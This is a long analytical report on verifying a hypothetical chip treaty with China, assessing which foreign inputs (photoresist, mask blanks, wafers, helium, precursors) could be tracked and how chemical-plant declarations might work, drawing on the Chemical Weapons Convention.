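Many outlets report that Japan amended its export rules in November 2025 to put ArF and EUV photoresist under case-by-case licensing. In most versions, officials now take 90 days to review an application instead of 30, and about 110 Chinese companies face closer checks. Báo Mới, CFi.CN and yam News each repeat some or all of these claims. The story was consistent with the worsening relations between Japan and China after Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's remarks about Taiwan that month. China later restricted exports of rare earths to Japan.

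自由財經, citing Reuters, reported that Kihara Minoru, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, said no such change had taken place as far as he knew. There could still have been a change he didn't know about, so the trade ministry's own documents are better evidence.

Japan did amend its export rules that month, but the ministry's description of the changes doesn't match the story. METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025) lists three additions to the control list: peptide synthesisers, certain alloy powders, and modules that contain programmable logic chips. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025), a set of slides for exporters, describes the same additions. Neither document mentions photoresist, a longer review or a list of Chinese companies.

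The ministry's more detailed Japanese summary doesn't mention photoresist either. It lists only some of the revised specifications for "integrated circuits and semiconductors", so a small change of wording can't be ruled out from the summary alone. A table on technology transfers in the accompanying circular refers to the photoresist entry by the same number before and after the amendment, which shows that Japan already controlled some photoresists.

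It is harder to establish which photoresists Japan controlled. In the 2011 version of the rules, published by Japanese Law Translation, the entry covers positive photoresists, in which the exposed part dissolves, if they work with light below 245 nanometres. That includes ArF photoresist, which uses 193-nanometre light, but not KrF, which uses 248. The rules then set the same threshold for exposure machines, but the machine threshold has since dropped to 193 nanometres, according to a 2026 guide from CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls. If the photoresist threshold moved with it, ArF photoresist is no longer on the list, because the entry would cover only wavelengths below 193 nanometres. The 2019 dispute with South Korea is consistent with this, since EUV photoresist was the only kind Japan restricted then. The dispute also shows that exporters of EUV photoresist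 needed a licence long before 2025.

The same summary shows that Japan did tighten a different control. Since December 2024, companies have had to report to the ministry before transferring certain sensitive technologies abroad, and photoresist technology was among the first listed. The November 2025 amendment added more technologies from January 2026. The scheme covers know-how, such as recipes and production methods, and doesn't require a licence for each bottle of photoresist. Some reporters may have confused the two.

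The published record therefore doesn't support the claim that Japan created a new licence requirement for photoresist in November 2025. Officials could still have slowed reviews or asked exporters for more documents without changing the rules.

The reports of a complete cut-off are weaker still. At the end of June 2026, posts on Chinese social media claimed that JSR, Tokyo Ohka, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm had stopped taking Chinese orders and withdrawn their technical staff. yam News traced the story to self-published accounts and found no confirmation from the companies or Chinese state media. A Korean newspaper had published a nearly identical story in December 2025, and TrendForce (2025) covered allegations about Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka that same month. Articles from September and November 2026 still describe slow licensing and uncertain supply, which suggests that China had not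 lost its main suppliers.

Customs figures can't confirm or rule out the alleged cut-off, because the slight rise in imports from Japan in early 2026 came before it and the customs code also seems to cover many cheaper products.

If ArF photoresist is outside Japan's control list, exporters normally don't need a licence to sell it, and the government may not have a complete record of who buys it. Japan would then have to create a new reporting requirement before it could give those records to a treaty body.

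### Tracking photoresist under a treaty

Photoresist has few sellers, which helps import tracking. Four Japanese companies held 72.5 percent of the world market in 2021, according to figures in 自由財經, and CFi.CN puts the Japanese share of the Chinese market at 76 percent. But if that 76 percent share also applied to ArF photoresist and China used 210 tonnes a year, about 50 tonnes would still come from non-Japanese companies, enough for five of the larger hypothetical fabs.

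A treaty would therefore also need reports from DuPont in the United States, Dongjin Semichem in South Korea and Merck in Germany. It would have to cover factories that Japanese companies own abroad, including JSR's joint venture in Belgium. South Korea and the European Union might agree to this more readily if every seller had to report, because otherwise an honest company could lose Chinese customers to one that kept its sales private.

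Photoresist is also useful to track because it degrades in storage. Makers typically guarantee advanced photoresist for six to twelve months if it is kept cold. Some of the acid generator breaks down, side groups fall off the resin and particles grow in the liquid. A fab can test an old bottle and use it after the guarantee expires, but the risk of defects rises with every extra month. A hidden fab would therefore have to buy photoresist regularly or rotate its stock through declared fabs.

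The dry ingredients probably keep much longer than mixed photoresist. A state could store resin powder and photoacid generator in cold, dark, dry conditions and have a domestic company dissolve them as needed. With the proportions assumed above, a ten-year supply for the larger fab would be 5 tonnes of resin and half a tonne of photoacid generator, which would fit in a small warehouse. Tracking ingredients would therefore lose much of the benefit of photoresist's short life. The state would still need a company that could mix photoresist to the required purity, but that company could practise on imported ingredients before a treaty began.

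Smuggling is also feasible. The larger fab needs about 200 kilograms of ArF photoresist a week, and the smallest needs only 20. Customs officers would struggle to find one refrigerated box among ordinary chemical shipments, or to tell an ArF photoresist from a cheaper type without a laboratory test.

Sellers' records are more reliable than border checks because even smuggled photoresist must first be bought from a maker. If a trading company in Malaysia ordered 10 tonnes, the maker would know that the buyer had no fab. A cheat would be less likely to be caught diverting small amounts from real fabs in several countries. To detect this, a treaty body would need sellers' records for the whole world, and governments outside China would have to let inspectors check how much photoresist some of their fabs use.

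### EUV photoresist

Japanese companies control even more of the market for EUV photoresist, 95 percent according to an estimate cited by TrendForce. But as long as no Chinese fab has a working EUV machine, access to this resist does not limit how many 7-nanometre-class chips SMIC, or a hidden fab using the same method, can make.

The dependence would start to matter once the Shenzhen prototype, or a successor, could pattern wafers reliably. Chinese companies would then need a photoresist that works with far fewer photons. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of an ArF photon, so the same amount of light energy contains about a fourteenth as many photons. Their number then varies randomly by almost four times as much relative to the average, and a line can break because too few photons landed in one spot. Chinese companies have no machine to test such a photoresist on yet, so their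 product may well arrive later than the machine.

Foreign sellers should start reporting EUV photoresist orders before that happens. China has no commercial production that uses the material, so an order for even a few litres would suggest someone was testing an EUV machine or developing a substitute. Researchers can also test EUV photoresists with electron beams or at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense light, so an order wouldn't prove that a machine was running. But it would give the other parties a good reason to ask what the buyer was doing.

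## Other inputs likely to stay foreign

A material may remain foreign because China lacks suitable mineral deposits, because foreign makers guard the know-how, or because the market is too small for anyone in China to have tried making it. Money and time usually solve the last two problems, but they can do little about a lack of deposits.

As with photoresist, the question for a treaty is whether Chinese companies can supply a single hidden fab. The larger hypothetical fab, which starts 10,000 wafers a month, is a convenient benchmark.

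### Mask blanks

A mask blank is the unpatterned plate that a mask shop makes into a photomask. It is a square of very pure synthetic quartz glass about 15 centimetres across, coated with thin films that block or weaken light. The mask shop cuts the circuit pattern into those films. A flaw in the blank can be copied onto every wafer exposed through the mask.

China has gone from four or five independent mask shops to more than 15 in about five years, according to HK01's *晶片產業之戰*, but the shops still buy nearly all their mask blanks from Japan. A product director at Zhongke Zhuoer, one of the few Chinese producers of blanks, told the outlet that China needs about 120,000 a month and can make 2,000 to 3,000. Most of those are simple types. Hoya and Shin-Etsu supply almost all the blanks for ArF masks, and CFi.CN puts the Chinese share at close to zero. Export controls keep EUV blanks out of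 China. Hoya has over 70 percent of the EUV blank market, according to IT之家's *消息称豪雅空白 EUV 掩膜产能有限，影响三星电子芯片扩产*.

The obstacle is know-how in several trades. HK01 reports that Chinese glass makers mostly reach a purity of 99.999 percent, whereas lithography needs at least 99.9999999 percent. An unnamed Chinese executive told the outlet that the best domestic batches of simple blanks have three to five times as many defects as Japanese ones, and that the more advanced ArF blanks have roughly ten times as many. Hoya makes, polishes and coats its own glass and also produces finished masks, so its engineers can trace a defect to its cause. Market size matters too, since investors have funded mask shops and left blanks to a handful of companies.

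Buying a foreign producer may be quicker. Juhe Materials, a Chinese company, completed its purchase of the blank business of South Korea's SK Enpulse in March 2026. Under the plan described in 钛媒体's *聚和材料：空白掩膜版产品已通过SK海力士等国内外半导体客户的量产验证*, Chinese customers will test the Korean-made blanks for at least six months, then switch to the same product from a Chinese factory. It isn't clear that these blanks are good enough for 7-nanometre-class chips. Another Korean producer, S&S Tech, has reached only about 55 nanometres with its advanced ArF blanks, according to HK01.

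Mask blanks are hard to make but very easy to stockpile. The hypothetical chip with 84 exposures needs 84 masks, about 40 of them for ArF light, and each mask can be used on many thousands of wafers. Two hundred blanks would allow for spares and spoiled plates, and would weigh about 65 kilograms. China's mask shops use 200 blanks in little more than an hour.

A secret programme could also tolerate uneven quality. The executive said that in a run of ten Chinese plates, two or three may measure very well while others fall outside specification. A commercial mask shop can't accept that variation, but a programme that needs 40 good plates could inspect a few hundred and discard the rest.

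### Wafers for advanced logic

Five companies have long dominated the market for 300-millimetre wafers: Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. Advanced logic chips need especially flat wafers with very few crystal defects.

China has caught up quickly. An analyst at Bernstein Research quoted by 聯合新聞網 estimates that Chinese producers had 28 percent of world capacity for these wafers in 2025, up from 3 percent in 2020, and that China made half of those it used. The 70 percent target that Semafor reported without a date is for 2026. Chinese chipmakers treat it as an "unspoken mandate", according to The Korea Herald's *China's silicon wafer rise adds pressure in AI chip race*. DIGITIMES's *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026) reports that Eswin, a Xi'an producer, now makes and sells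 more than a million wafers a month and wants capacity for 1.8 million.

The remaining obstacle is quality, which depends on know-how. National Silicon Industry Group, Eswin's main domestic rival, says its wafers cover 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Eswin lists TSMC as a customer, but that is weak evidence of quality because chipmakers also buy cheaper wafers to test machines. Park Jae-geun of Hanyang University told The Korea Herald that companies like TSMC are unlikely to use Chinese wafers for advanced production.

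Tracking wafer imports would be close to useless for verification. CNews's *Китай наращивает независимость*, which retells a Nikkei report, says that part of China's 7- to 5-nanometre output still depends on foreign wafers, which implies that Chinese wafers already serve the rest. The hypothetical fab would need about 1 percent of the wafers Eswin makes each month, and it could accept more defects than TSMC would.

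Chinese companies have built so much capacity that some lose money on it, so market size is not an obstacle. National Silicon Industry Group is putting $1.6 billion into its main wafer subsidiary to reduce the losses, according to DIGITIMES's *China wafer champion turns to US$1.6B overhaul to stop losses* (2026).

### Polysilicon and crucible quartz

If China makes its own wafers, inspectors might instead track the materials that wafer makers buy. Wafer makers start with polysilicon, chunks of silicon that contain as little as one foreign atom in a hundred billion. The best-known suppliers of this electronic-grade polysilicon are Wacker in Germany, Hemlock in the United States and Tokuyama in Japan. China makes most of the world's polysilicon, but nearly all of it goes into solar panels, which tolerate more impurities. A few Chinese companies also sell the electronic grade. The obstacle for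 China is know-how, but its solar industry has plenty of engineers who understand the process.

A finished wafer weighs about 128 grams. If the wafer maker loses about the same amount in trimming and sawing, each wafer requires about 250 grams of polysilicon, and the hypothetical fab's wafers require 30 tonnes a year. China's solar industry uses more than a million tonnes a year.

The wafer maker melts the polysilicon in a crucible of fused quartz. The hot silicon slowly dissolves the crucible's inner wall, so impurities in the quartz end up in the silicon crystal. Quartz is one of the most common minerals on Earth, but in most deposits traces of aluminium, lithium and other elements sit inside the quartz crystals, where washing can't reach them. The mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, have unusually clean quartz and supply much of the world's best crucible sand. Flooding from Hurricane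 Helene halted the mines in September 2024.

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Natural Resources recognised high-purity quartz as a separate mineral and announced deposits in Henan and Xinjiang. Geology is still the main obstacle, because a good sample doesn't guarantee thousands of tonnes of the same quality. Purification takes know-how too. Crucible makers can also use a lining of synthetic silica, which costs more but doesn't depend on a mine.

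Quartz would be a weak signal even if every grain came from North Carolina. Suppose one crucible holds 400 kilograms of silicon, enough for 1,600 wafers. Making the hypothetical fab's wafers would then take 75 crucibles a year, but the fab would buy none of them. The sand would go to a crucible maker that serves both solar and chip companies, the crucibles to a wafer maker, and the wafers to dozens of fabs. Quartz can also be stockpiled, since it keeps indefinitely.

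### Helium and the 2026 shock

Fabs blow helium behind wafers to cool them during etching, because no other inert gas conducts heat as well. They also use it to carry vapours into deposition chambers and to find leaks in vacuum systems. Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and companies extract it from natural gas.

China imported 84 percent of its helium in 2025, according to *“黄金气体”战略刚需* by Cui and Zhang (2026) of the Chinese rating agency Dagong. Qatar supplied 54.6 percent of the imports and Russia about 44 percent. Geology is the main obstacle to domestic production. Gas from Chinese fields contains only 0.03 to 0.05 percent helium, compared with 1 to 7 percent in the richest foreign fields, Peng reports in *China helium prices surge as Middle East disruption tightens supply*. At 0.04 percent, a company must process 2,500 cubic metres of gas to get one cubic metre of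 helium.

Chinese companies can recover helium from natural gas that contains very little of it by liquefying the gas. The helium stays behind as vapour, and its concentration can rise from 0.05 to 30 percent. Peng reports that China also proved 4.07 billion cubic metres of new helium reserves between 2021 and 2025, equal to about 125 years of use at the 2025 rate. But companies can extract this helium only as fast as they extract the gas that contains it. Cui and Zhang expect domestic sources to keep supplying less than 20 percent of China's helium in the near term, even if every current project succeeds.

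War in the Gulf closed the Strait of Hormuz at the end of February 2026, and Iranian strikes stopped production at Ras Laffan, the Qatari complex that made about 30 percent of the world's helium. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* dates the strikes to 28 February and Trivium's *Party Balloon Shortage* to 18 March, so there may have been more than one round. In April, Russia introduced helium export controls that run to the end of 2027 and cut Asia's quota to 40 percent of the 2025 level. Cui and Zhang estimate that China was then short of more than 60 percent of its supply.

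By the end of April, the price of high-purity Chinese helium had risen more than 490 percent since the start of the year. At the end of June, it was still 145 percent above its late-February level, according to SunSirs, a Chinese price service. On 10 July, China banned helium exports to "safeguard domestic supply", a commerce ministry spokesman said (Nurmamat 2026, *Helium squeeze*). China was still importing large amounts of helium in late August (Li 2026, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*).

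Chinese fabs were poorly prepared for the helium shortage. Trivium, a consultancy, wrote that China had no state helium reserve and that few of its fabs had large stocks or recycling systems. Smaller fabs could run out within weeks, while the leading chipmakers elsewhere in Asia might last six months. The head of China sales at a Swiss valve maker said in March that the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others, according to Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). Cui and Zhang write that chip plants had to cut output, but don't say which plants or by how much. Peng reports that fabs worldwide were stockpiling helium, including some originally meant for hospitals and laboratories.

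The shortage shows how exposed China is to a cut-off, but a hidden fab could withstand one because it needs so little helium. A consultant quoted in Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain* says each wafer takes 8 to 10 litres of liquid helium at 45 nanometres and about 240 litres at 2 nanometres. He must mean litres of gas. A litre of liquid helium becomes roughly 750 litres of gas, so at 240 litres of liquid per wafer, about a million wafers would use up the world's annual output.

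Suppose a 7-nanometre-class wafer takes 100 litres of gas. The hypothetical fab would then use

10,000 × 12 × 0.1 m³ = 12,000 cubic metres a year,

or one part in 2,700 of China's consumption of 32.6 million cubic metres. China's own wells and gas plants produced 4.63 million cubic metres in 2025, enough for almost 400 such fabs. Not all of that is pure enough, but a single plant in Chongqing extracts about 280 cubic metres a day at 99.9999 percent purity, which would supply eight of them.

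Helium therefore fails the foreign-only test today, even though China may import most of its supply for decades. A national material balance wouldn't help either, because a 1 percent error in imports would exceed the annual use of 20 hidden fabs. Before the ban, inspectors would also have had to subtract Russian helium that China resold to the rest of Asia and Europe, a trade described in The Oregon Group's *China's helium ban strengthens US grip on global supply*.

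Helium is hard to store as a liquid, and Peng reports that shipping containers hold it for only 35 to 48 days before it starts to boil off. But compressed helium gas keeps for years, and a year's supply for the hypothetical fab would fill only a few tube trailers. The United States has become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*), whereas China has relied on Qatar and Russia. Helium has few sellers, but Russia would have little reason to report its customers to a treaty body set up by the United States and China.

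### Deposition precursors

Precursors are the chemicals that form thin films. Some are ordinary gases such as silane, but the advanced ones are often metal compounds that must evaporate without breaking down, react only at the surface and leave almost no residue. Advanced logic chips need them for the insulating layer under each transistor's gate, often made of hafnium oxide, and for the linings that keep copper from leaking into its surroundings. Leading foreign makers include Merck, Air Liquide, Entegris and Japan's Adeka.

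Chinese fabs are now testing some domestic precursors, according to Liao, but the best precursors remain among the hardest materials to replace. The obstacle is know-how. A precursor works only with the right delivery system and deposition machine, and a chemical company can't learn how to match them by itself. Chinese companies have also bought expertise. Yoke Technology, for example, owns the Korean precursor maker UP Chemical.

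These precursors are among the most specific inputs a treaty could list, and a fab needs very little of them. A film of hafnium oxide 2 nanometres thick on a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 1.4 milligrams. If a tenth of the precursor ends up in the film, each wafer takes about 27 milligrams of precursor, and the hypothetical fab uses roughly 3 kilograms a year. The sides of the transistors' fins also need coating, which might raise that to 10 kilograms.

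Such a small market discourages Chinese companies from developing a substitute, but it also lets a state buy ten years' supply in a single order that wouldn't stand out. Some precursors decompose within a year or two, but others, such as hafnium chloride, last much longer if kept dry.

### Polishing slurries and pads

Polishing uses far more material. If a wafer goes through 20 polishing steps and each takes 200 millilitres of slurry, the hypothetical fab needs about 480 tonnes a year. Slurry also settles and clumps in storage, so a state would struggle to hide a ten-year supply.

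China already makes a good deal of its own polishing materials, which makes tracking their import less useful. Liao ranks them among China's strongest chip materials, calling Anji Technology a representative slurry maker and saying Dinglong has made visible progress in pads. Chinese suppliers overcame much of their lack of know-how by adjusting their formulas alongside local fabs. Liao adds that they can build up experience on memory and older chips before moving to the most advanced ones.

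One slurry ingredient might remain foreign for longer. Many fine slurries use exceptionally pure and uniform silica grains, and Japan's Fuso Chemical is a leading supplier. If the grains make up 5 percent of the slurry, the hypothetical fab would need 24 tonnes of them a year, almost 50 times the weight of its photoresist resin. A supply that large would be easier to notice than a few kilograms of precursor. But wafer makers also polish with silica, and some slurries use other abrasives.

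### Pipes, seals, filters and water resins

Some goods don't become part of a chip but touch the materials used to make it. Fabs carry acids through pipes made of PFA, a fluorine-based plastic that hardly reacts with anything and sheds very few particles. They seal plasma chambers with rings of perfluoroelastomer, a rubber that survives heat and corrosive gas. Filters with pores a few nanometres wide clean photoresist and other liquids just before use. Ion-exchange resins, beads that swap unwanted ions for hydrogen and hydroxide ions, remove the last dissolved salts from rinse water.

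American, Japanese and European companies lead in the most demanding grades of all four. Chemours and Daikin make the plastics, for example, and Entegris and Pall make filters. Chinese chemical companies produce large amounts of fluoropolymers and ion-exchange resins, so they have the basic chemistry, but they still have to prove that their products don't leach metals or shed particles over months of use. The obstacle is partly know-how and partly market size, because a fab saves little by changing filter suppliers and risks a great deal.

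How often a fab buys these goods determines what tracking them could reveal. It buys most of its piping once, before it opens, so a large order from an unregistered address would be an early warning of construction. It replaces seals and filters throughout its life, as it does the machine parts discussed later, though a resin bed can last a year or more. Drug factories, solar plants and display makers buy many of the same things, but few of them need the finest filters.

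China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, said in January 2026 that China had developed its own glass containers for advanced photoresist and that they had worked well in production-line trials. Kenh14's *Một chiếc chai thủy tinh trong tay Trung Quốc*, which reports his statement second-hand, adds that Japanese suppliers had previously controlled almost the whole market. If the account is accurate, officials are already paying attention to little-known inputs as well as the materials that make headlines, so a product may not stay foreign for long just because it is obscure.

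### Materials for packaging

A finished processor sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the computer. Manufacturers build the substrate's fine wiring in layers separated by an insulating film. The Japanese company Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of this build-up film for high-performance processors. The core of the board contains glass cloth, and large AI processors need a type that barely expands when heated, so that the board doesn't warp. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, is the leading supplier of that cloth.

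Chinese companies are developing build-up film, and some have begun to sell low-expansion cloth. Know-how is the main obstacle for both. The film must match the expansion of copper and still have a smooth surface that the wiring sticks to. The cloth requires a special glass that is difficult to melt and draw into thread.

Tracking these materials would reveal packaging but not wafer production. A processor cut from a wafer made secretly in China needs the same film as one cut from a wafer made in Taiwan and stockpiled before the treaty. Tracking could still help inspectors check declarations. If a substrate were 7 centimetres square with 16 layers of film, a million processors would need about 78,000 square metres, and inspectors could question a packaging plant that bought much more than its reported output required. But makers of ordinary server and desktop processors use the film too,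 and a hidden fab could store its finished wafers for years before anyone packaged them.

### Inputs that China already dominates

Import records can't reveal a shortage of something China sells to everyone else. China mines about four-fifths of the world's tungsten, the metal in the tungsten hexafluoride that fabs use for wiring. It is the largest producer of fluorspar, the mineral used to make hydrogen fluoride and most other fluorine chemicals. It also refines most of the world's rare earths, including cerium for polishing slurries and yttrium for the coatings that protect etching chambers.

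China also produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium and more than half of its refined germanium. Gallium matters mainly for chips other than advanced logic, but makers of advanced logic use small amounts of germanium in transistors. China's large air-separation plants, many of them at steelworks, supply neon for lithography lasers.

Other countries depend on China for these elements. The United States imports all its yttrium, and China's exports of yttrium oxide to the United States fell by about 75 percent in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths*. A foreign company may still buy a Chinese mineral, purify it and sell it back to China, as Japanese chemical makers have done with fluorine. In that case a treaty could track the purified product for a while, but it could never track the element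 itself.

### Scoring the candidates

The table applies the five trackability tests to inputs for a 7-nanometre-class fab without EUV at the end of 2026. "Foreign-only" means that Chinese companies can't supply the input to even one such fab. The scores for quartz, seals, filters and packaging materials are tentative because public evidence on them is thin. The evidence is fairly good for photoresist, wafers and helium.

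| Input | Indispensable | Foreign-only | Specific to advanced chips | Hard to stockpile | Few sellers | Main obstacle for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArF photoresist | Yes | Doubtful | Partly | Yes | Yes | Know-how |
| ArF resin and photoacid generators | Yes | Doubtful | Partly | No | Yes | Know-how, market size |
| EUV photoresist | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Know-how |
| ArF mask blanks | Yes | Probably | Partly | No | Yes | Know-how, market size |
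| 300-millimetre wafers | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Know-how |
| Electronic-grade polysilicon | Yes | Probably not | No | No | Partly | Know-how |
| Crucible quartz | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Geology |
| Helium | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Geology |
| Advanced precursors | Yes | Some | Yes | Mostly no | Partly | Know-how, market size |
| Slurries and pads | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Know-how |
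| Ultrapure silica grains | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Yes | Know-how |
| PFA piping | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Partly | Know-how |
| Perfluoroelastomer seals | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Partly | Know-how, market size |
| Finest filters | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | Yes | Know-how, market size |
| Ion-exchange resins | Yes | Probably not | No | Partly | Partly | Know-how |
| Build-up film | Partly | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Know-how |
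| Low-expansion glass cloth | Partly | Doubtful | No | No | Yes | Know-how |

No input passes all five. EUV photoresist comes closest, but SMIC's current method doesn't need it. ArF photoresist would be the best candidate if China's small output turned out to be unfit for the finest layers.

The pattern suggests a dilemma for treaty designers. Inputs limited by geology may stay foreign longest, but many industries use them, while China is trying hardest to replace the inputs most specific to advanced chips. The evidence supports the claim about geology for helium, but it is weaker for quartz because nobody outside the Chinese projects can yet say how good the new deposits are.

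The part about specific inputs is only partly true. Photoresist is fairly specific to advanced chips and attracts a lot of public money. But China's most forceful campaign is for wafers, which every fab uses, and mask blanks have drawn little investment even though China makes almost none of the ArF type. Chinese effort seems to depend more on a material's market size and publicity than on how specific it is to advanced chips. Tracking imports of specific but neglected inputs, such as ArF mask blanks and some precursors, might therefore work for a few extra years, unless listing them in a treaty prompted Beijing to replace them.

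The small quantities needed are a more serious problem. The hypothetical fab needs a few hundred mask blanks, a few kilograms of hafnium precursor and about 50 kilograms of photoacid generator. A state could buy all of this before a treaty took effect. Tracking several such inputs together would help somewhat, because a cheat would have to obtain all of them without being noticed. If each purchase had a 30 percent chance of exposing the fab and the chances were independent, four purchases would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, since one well-run front company could buy all four inputs, and anything stockpiled before the treaty began would lower the probability further.

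## Declaring domestic chemical plants

Once Chinese companies can supply a hidden fab, a treaty body has to know what they make and where they send it. China would therefore have to declare its chemical plants.

### What a plant would report

A useful declaration would give the plant's address and owner, its products by grade, its capacity, its output for the year, the amount it delivered to each customer, and its stocks. Suppose a plant starts the year with 4 tonnes of ArF photoresist in stock and makes 50 more. It delivers 48 tonnes to five declared fabs, throws away 1 and ends the year with 5. The figures balance, because 4 + 50 = 48 + 1 + 5. The fabs separately report what they receive, so inspectors can compare the two sets of records.

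To divert 10 tonnes to a hidden fab, the plant's managers would have to leave some output off the books, exaggerate waste, or persuade a declared fab to confirm deliveries it never received. Inspectors can use the plant's capacity to estimate how much output could be missing from the books. A 500-litre mixing vessel that produces one batch a week for 50 weeks makes 25,000 litres, or about 25 tonnes. If the plant has three such vessels and reports 50 tonnes, it could be hiding up to about 25 more. That gap alone doesn't prove diversion, because chemical plants often have idle equipment.

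The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already collects detailed reports on stocks. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that a nuclear facility lists the type, quantity, form and exact location of its material, and any changes since the last report. A photoresist plant could report the same details, plus batch numbers and production dates to make stock rotation easier to spot.

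Annual reports would be too slow for photoresist, because a plant could make a batch and a hidden fab could use it up months before the next report was due. Krawec notes that states can volunteer nuclear trade data every quarter or month, and a treaty could make quarterly reports compulsory. It could also require forecasts, which would give managers less freedom to adjust their figures afterwards. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states that make the most dangerous chemicals must declare planned production at least 90 days before the year begins, according to an October note by the OPCW (2025), which administers the convention.

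### How the Chemical Weapons Convention does it

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest working model. It bans chemical weapons but lets industry keep making chemicals with both peaceful and military uses if governments report the plants. China, the United States, Japan and South Korea are all parties. The convention lists the chemicals of greatest concern in three schedules and puts most other organic chemicals into a residual category. The facility counts below come from the OPCW (2025) report for 2024, and the Schedule 3 threshold comes from acts.co.za's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

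| Group | Examples | Output or use per year that triggers a declaration | Declared facilities worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost any production | 28 |
| Schedule 2: some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 457 |
| Schedule 3: large industrial uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 400 |
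| Other chemical production facilities | Acetone, methyl acrylate | 200 tonnes of organic chemicals at a site, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine at a plant | 4,617 |

The last category exists because such plants "can easily be misused" to make chemical weapons, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains. But governments report very little about them. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, they declare a site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and output within a broad range. One range runs from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a site could increase its output by thousands of tonnes without changing its entry. The entry doesn't include customers, stocks or capacity, so it can't be used for a material balance.

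Schedule 2 declarations are much closer to what a treaty on chip materials would need. They name the chemical and give each plant's capacity and the amounts the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. Companies that use enough of a listed chemical must report it too, so the treaty body gets reports from both the seller and the buyer. The thresholds also show that governments will report quantities as small as a kilogram if the list is short enough.

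### Would photoresist ingredients already count?

The convention almost completely misses photoresist. The photoacid generators in photoresist usually contain both sulphur and fluorine, so the 30-tonne threshold applies. But the larger hypothetical fab needs only about 50 kilograms of them a year, so a plant could supply about 600 such fabs before it reached the threshold.

The ArF photoresist China uses each year, about 210 tonnes by the earlier estimate, would contain roughly one tonne of photoacid generator. KrF photoresist might add 7 tonnes if it costs $250 a kilogram and contains the same proportion. A single Chinese plant could therefore supply the whole country without having to declare its output. In practice, several companies would share the production and make several different compounds.

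The resin is exempt at any tonnage because the convention's residual category covers only "discrete" organic chemicals. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2013) explain that this excludes polymers, whose molecules consist of repeating units. The resin's monomers are not exempt, and the notes list methyl acrylate, a simple relative of the monomers in ArF resins, as a declarable chemical. A company that makes a monomer and turns it into a polymer has to count the monomer. But 210 tonnes of photoresist need only about 10 tonnes of resin, far below the 200-tonne threshold.

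Many photoresist ingredients probably come from sites that are already on the list because they make other chemicals in bulk. Under the UK notes, a site must include the output of plants below the 30-tonne threshold in its total. The site reports that total as a range thousands of tonnes wide, which would not reveal one tonne of photoacid generator.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, production means a chemical reaction, and the UK notes exclude purification, distillation, filtration, formulation and blending. That makes sense for chemical weapons, because the dangerous step is making the molecule. In chip materials, the difficult step is often purification, so the convention leaves out the plants that matter most for verifying a chip treaty.

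The gap extends to other materials. Sulphuric acid and sulphur hexafluoride, an etching gas, are on the UK list of exempt chemicals because they contain no carbon, and hydrogen fluoride and silane are exempt for the same reason. Etching gases made of carbon and fluorine should be declarable if a plant makes more than 30 tonnes of one. The solvent is the photoresist ingredient most likely to appear in a declaration, but it would provide almost no evidence about chipmaking because paint makers also buy it in bulk.

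A chip treaty would need its own list, with declaration thresholds based on the smallest hidden fab worth finding. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month uses about 1 tonne of ArF photoresist a year. If plants that made less than 200 kilograms of photoresist a year were exempt, a state would need at least five of them to supply that fab without a declaration. Each plant would need its own purification equipment and staff, and the fab would have to cope with slight differences between the plants' products.

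### Which level to declare

Declarations could cover plants that make raw chemicals, purified ingredients or finished products. The choice determines how many plants the treaty body has to deal with and how easily it could notice a hidden fab's share of the output.

Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention give a starting point for counting raw-chemical plants. China's official report *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)* says the country declared 1,425 industrial facilities for 2014, including 1,211 in the category for unscheduled organic chemicals. *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)* gives 1,347, or 26 percent of the world total. If its share has stayed the same, China would have about 1,430 of the 5,502 facilities the OPCW counted for 2024.

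Those figures leave out small producers of organic chemicals and plants that make only acids, industrial gases, metals or polymers, but they include many plants whose products have no use in a fab. If the missing plants are half as numerous as the declared ones, the total is about 2,100, and if they are twice as numerous, it is about 4,300. Declarations at this level would take a lot of work and provide little information. A hidden fab's 10 tonnes of photoresist contain a little over 9 tonnes of solvent, which nobody could pick out from the sales of a large solvent plant.

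Finished products come from far fewer plants, but no complete public register of them exists. The ranges below are judgements based on the companies named in trade publications and company filings. The lower numbers are mostly based on one site per established producer, and the higher ones include possible second sites and little-known companies.

| Finished product | Rough number of Chinese sites |
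|---|---|
| Wafers | 10–25 |
| Photoresists | 10–25 |
| Masks and mask blanks | 20–35 |
| Electronic gases | 30–100 |
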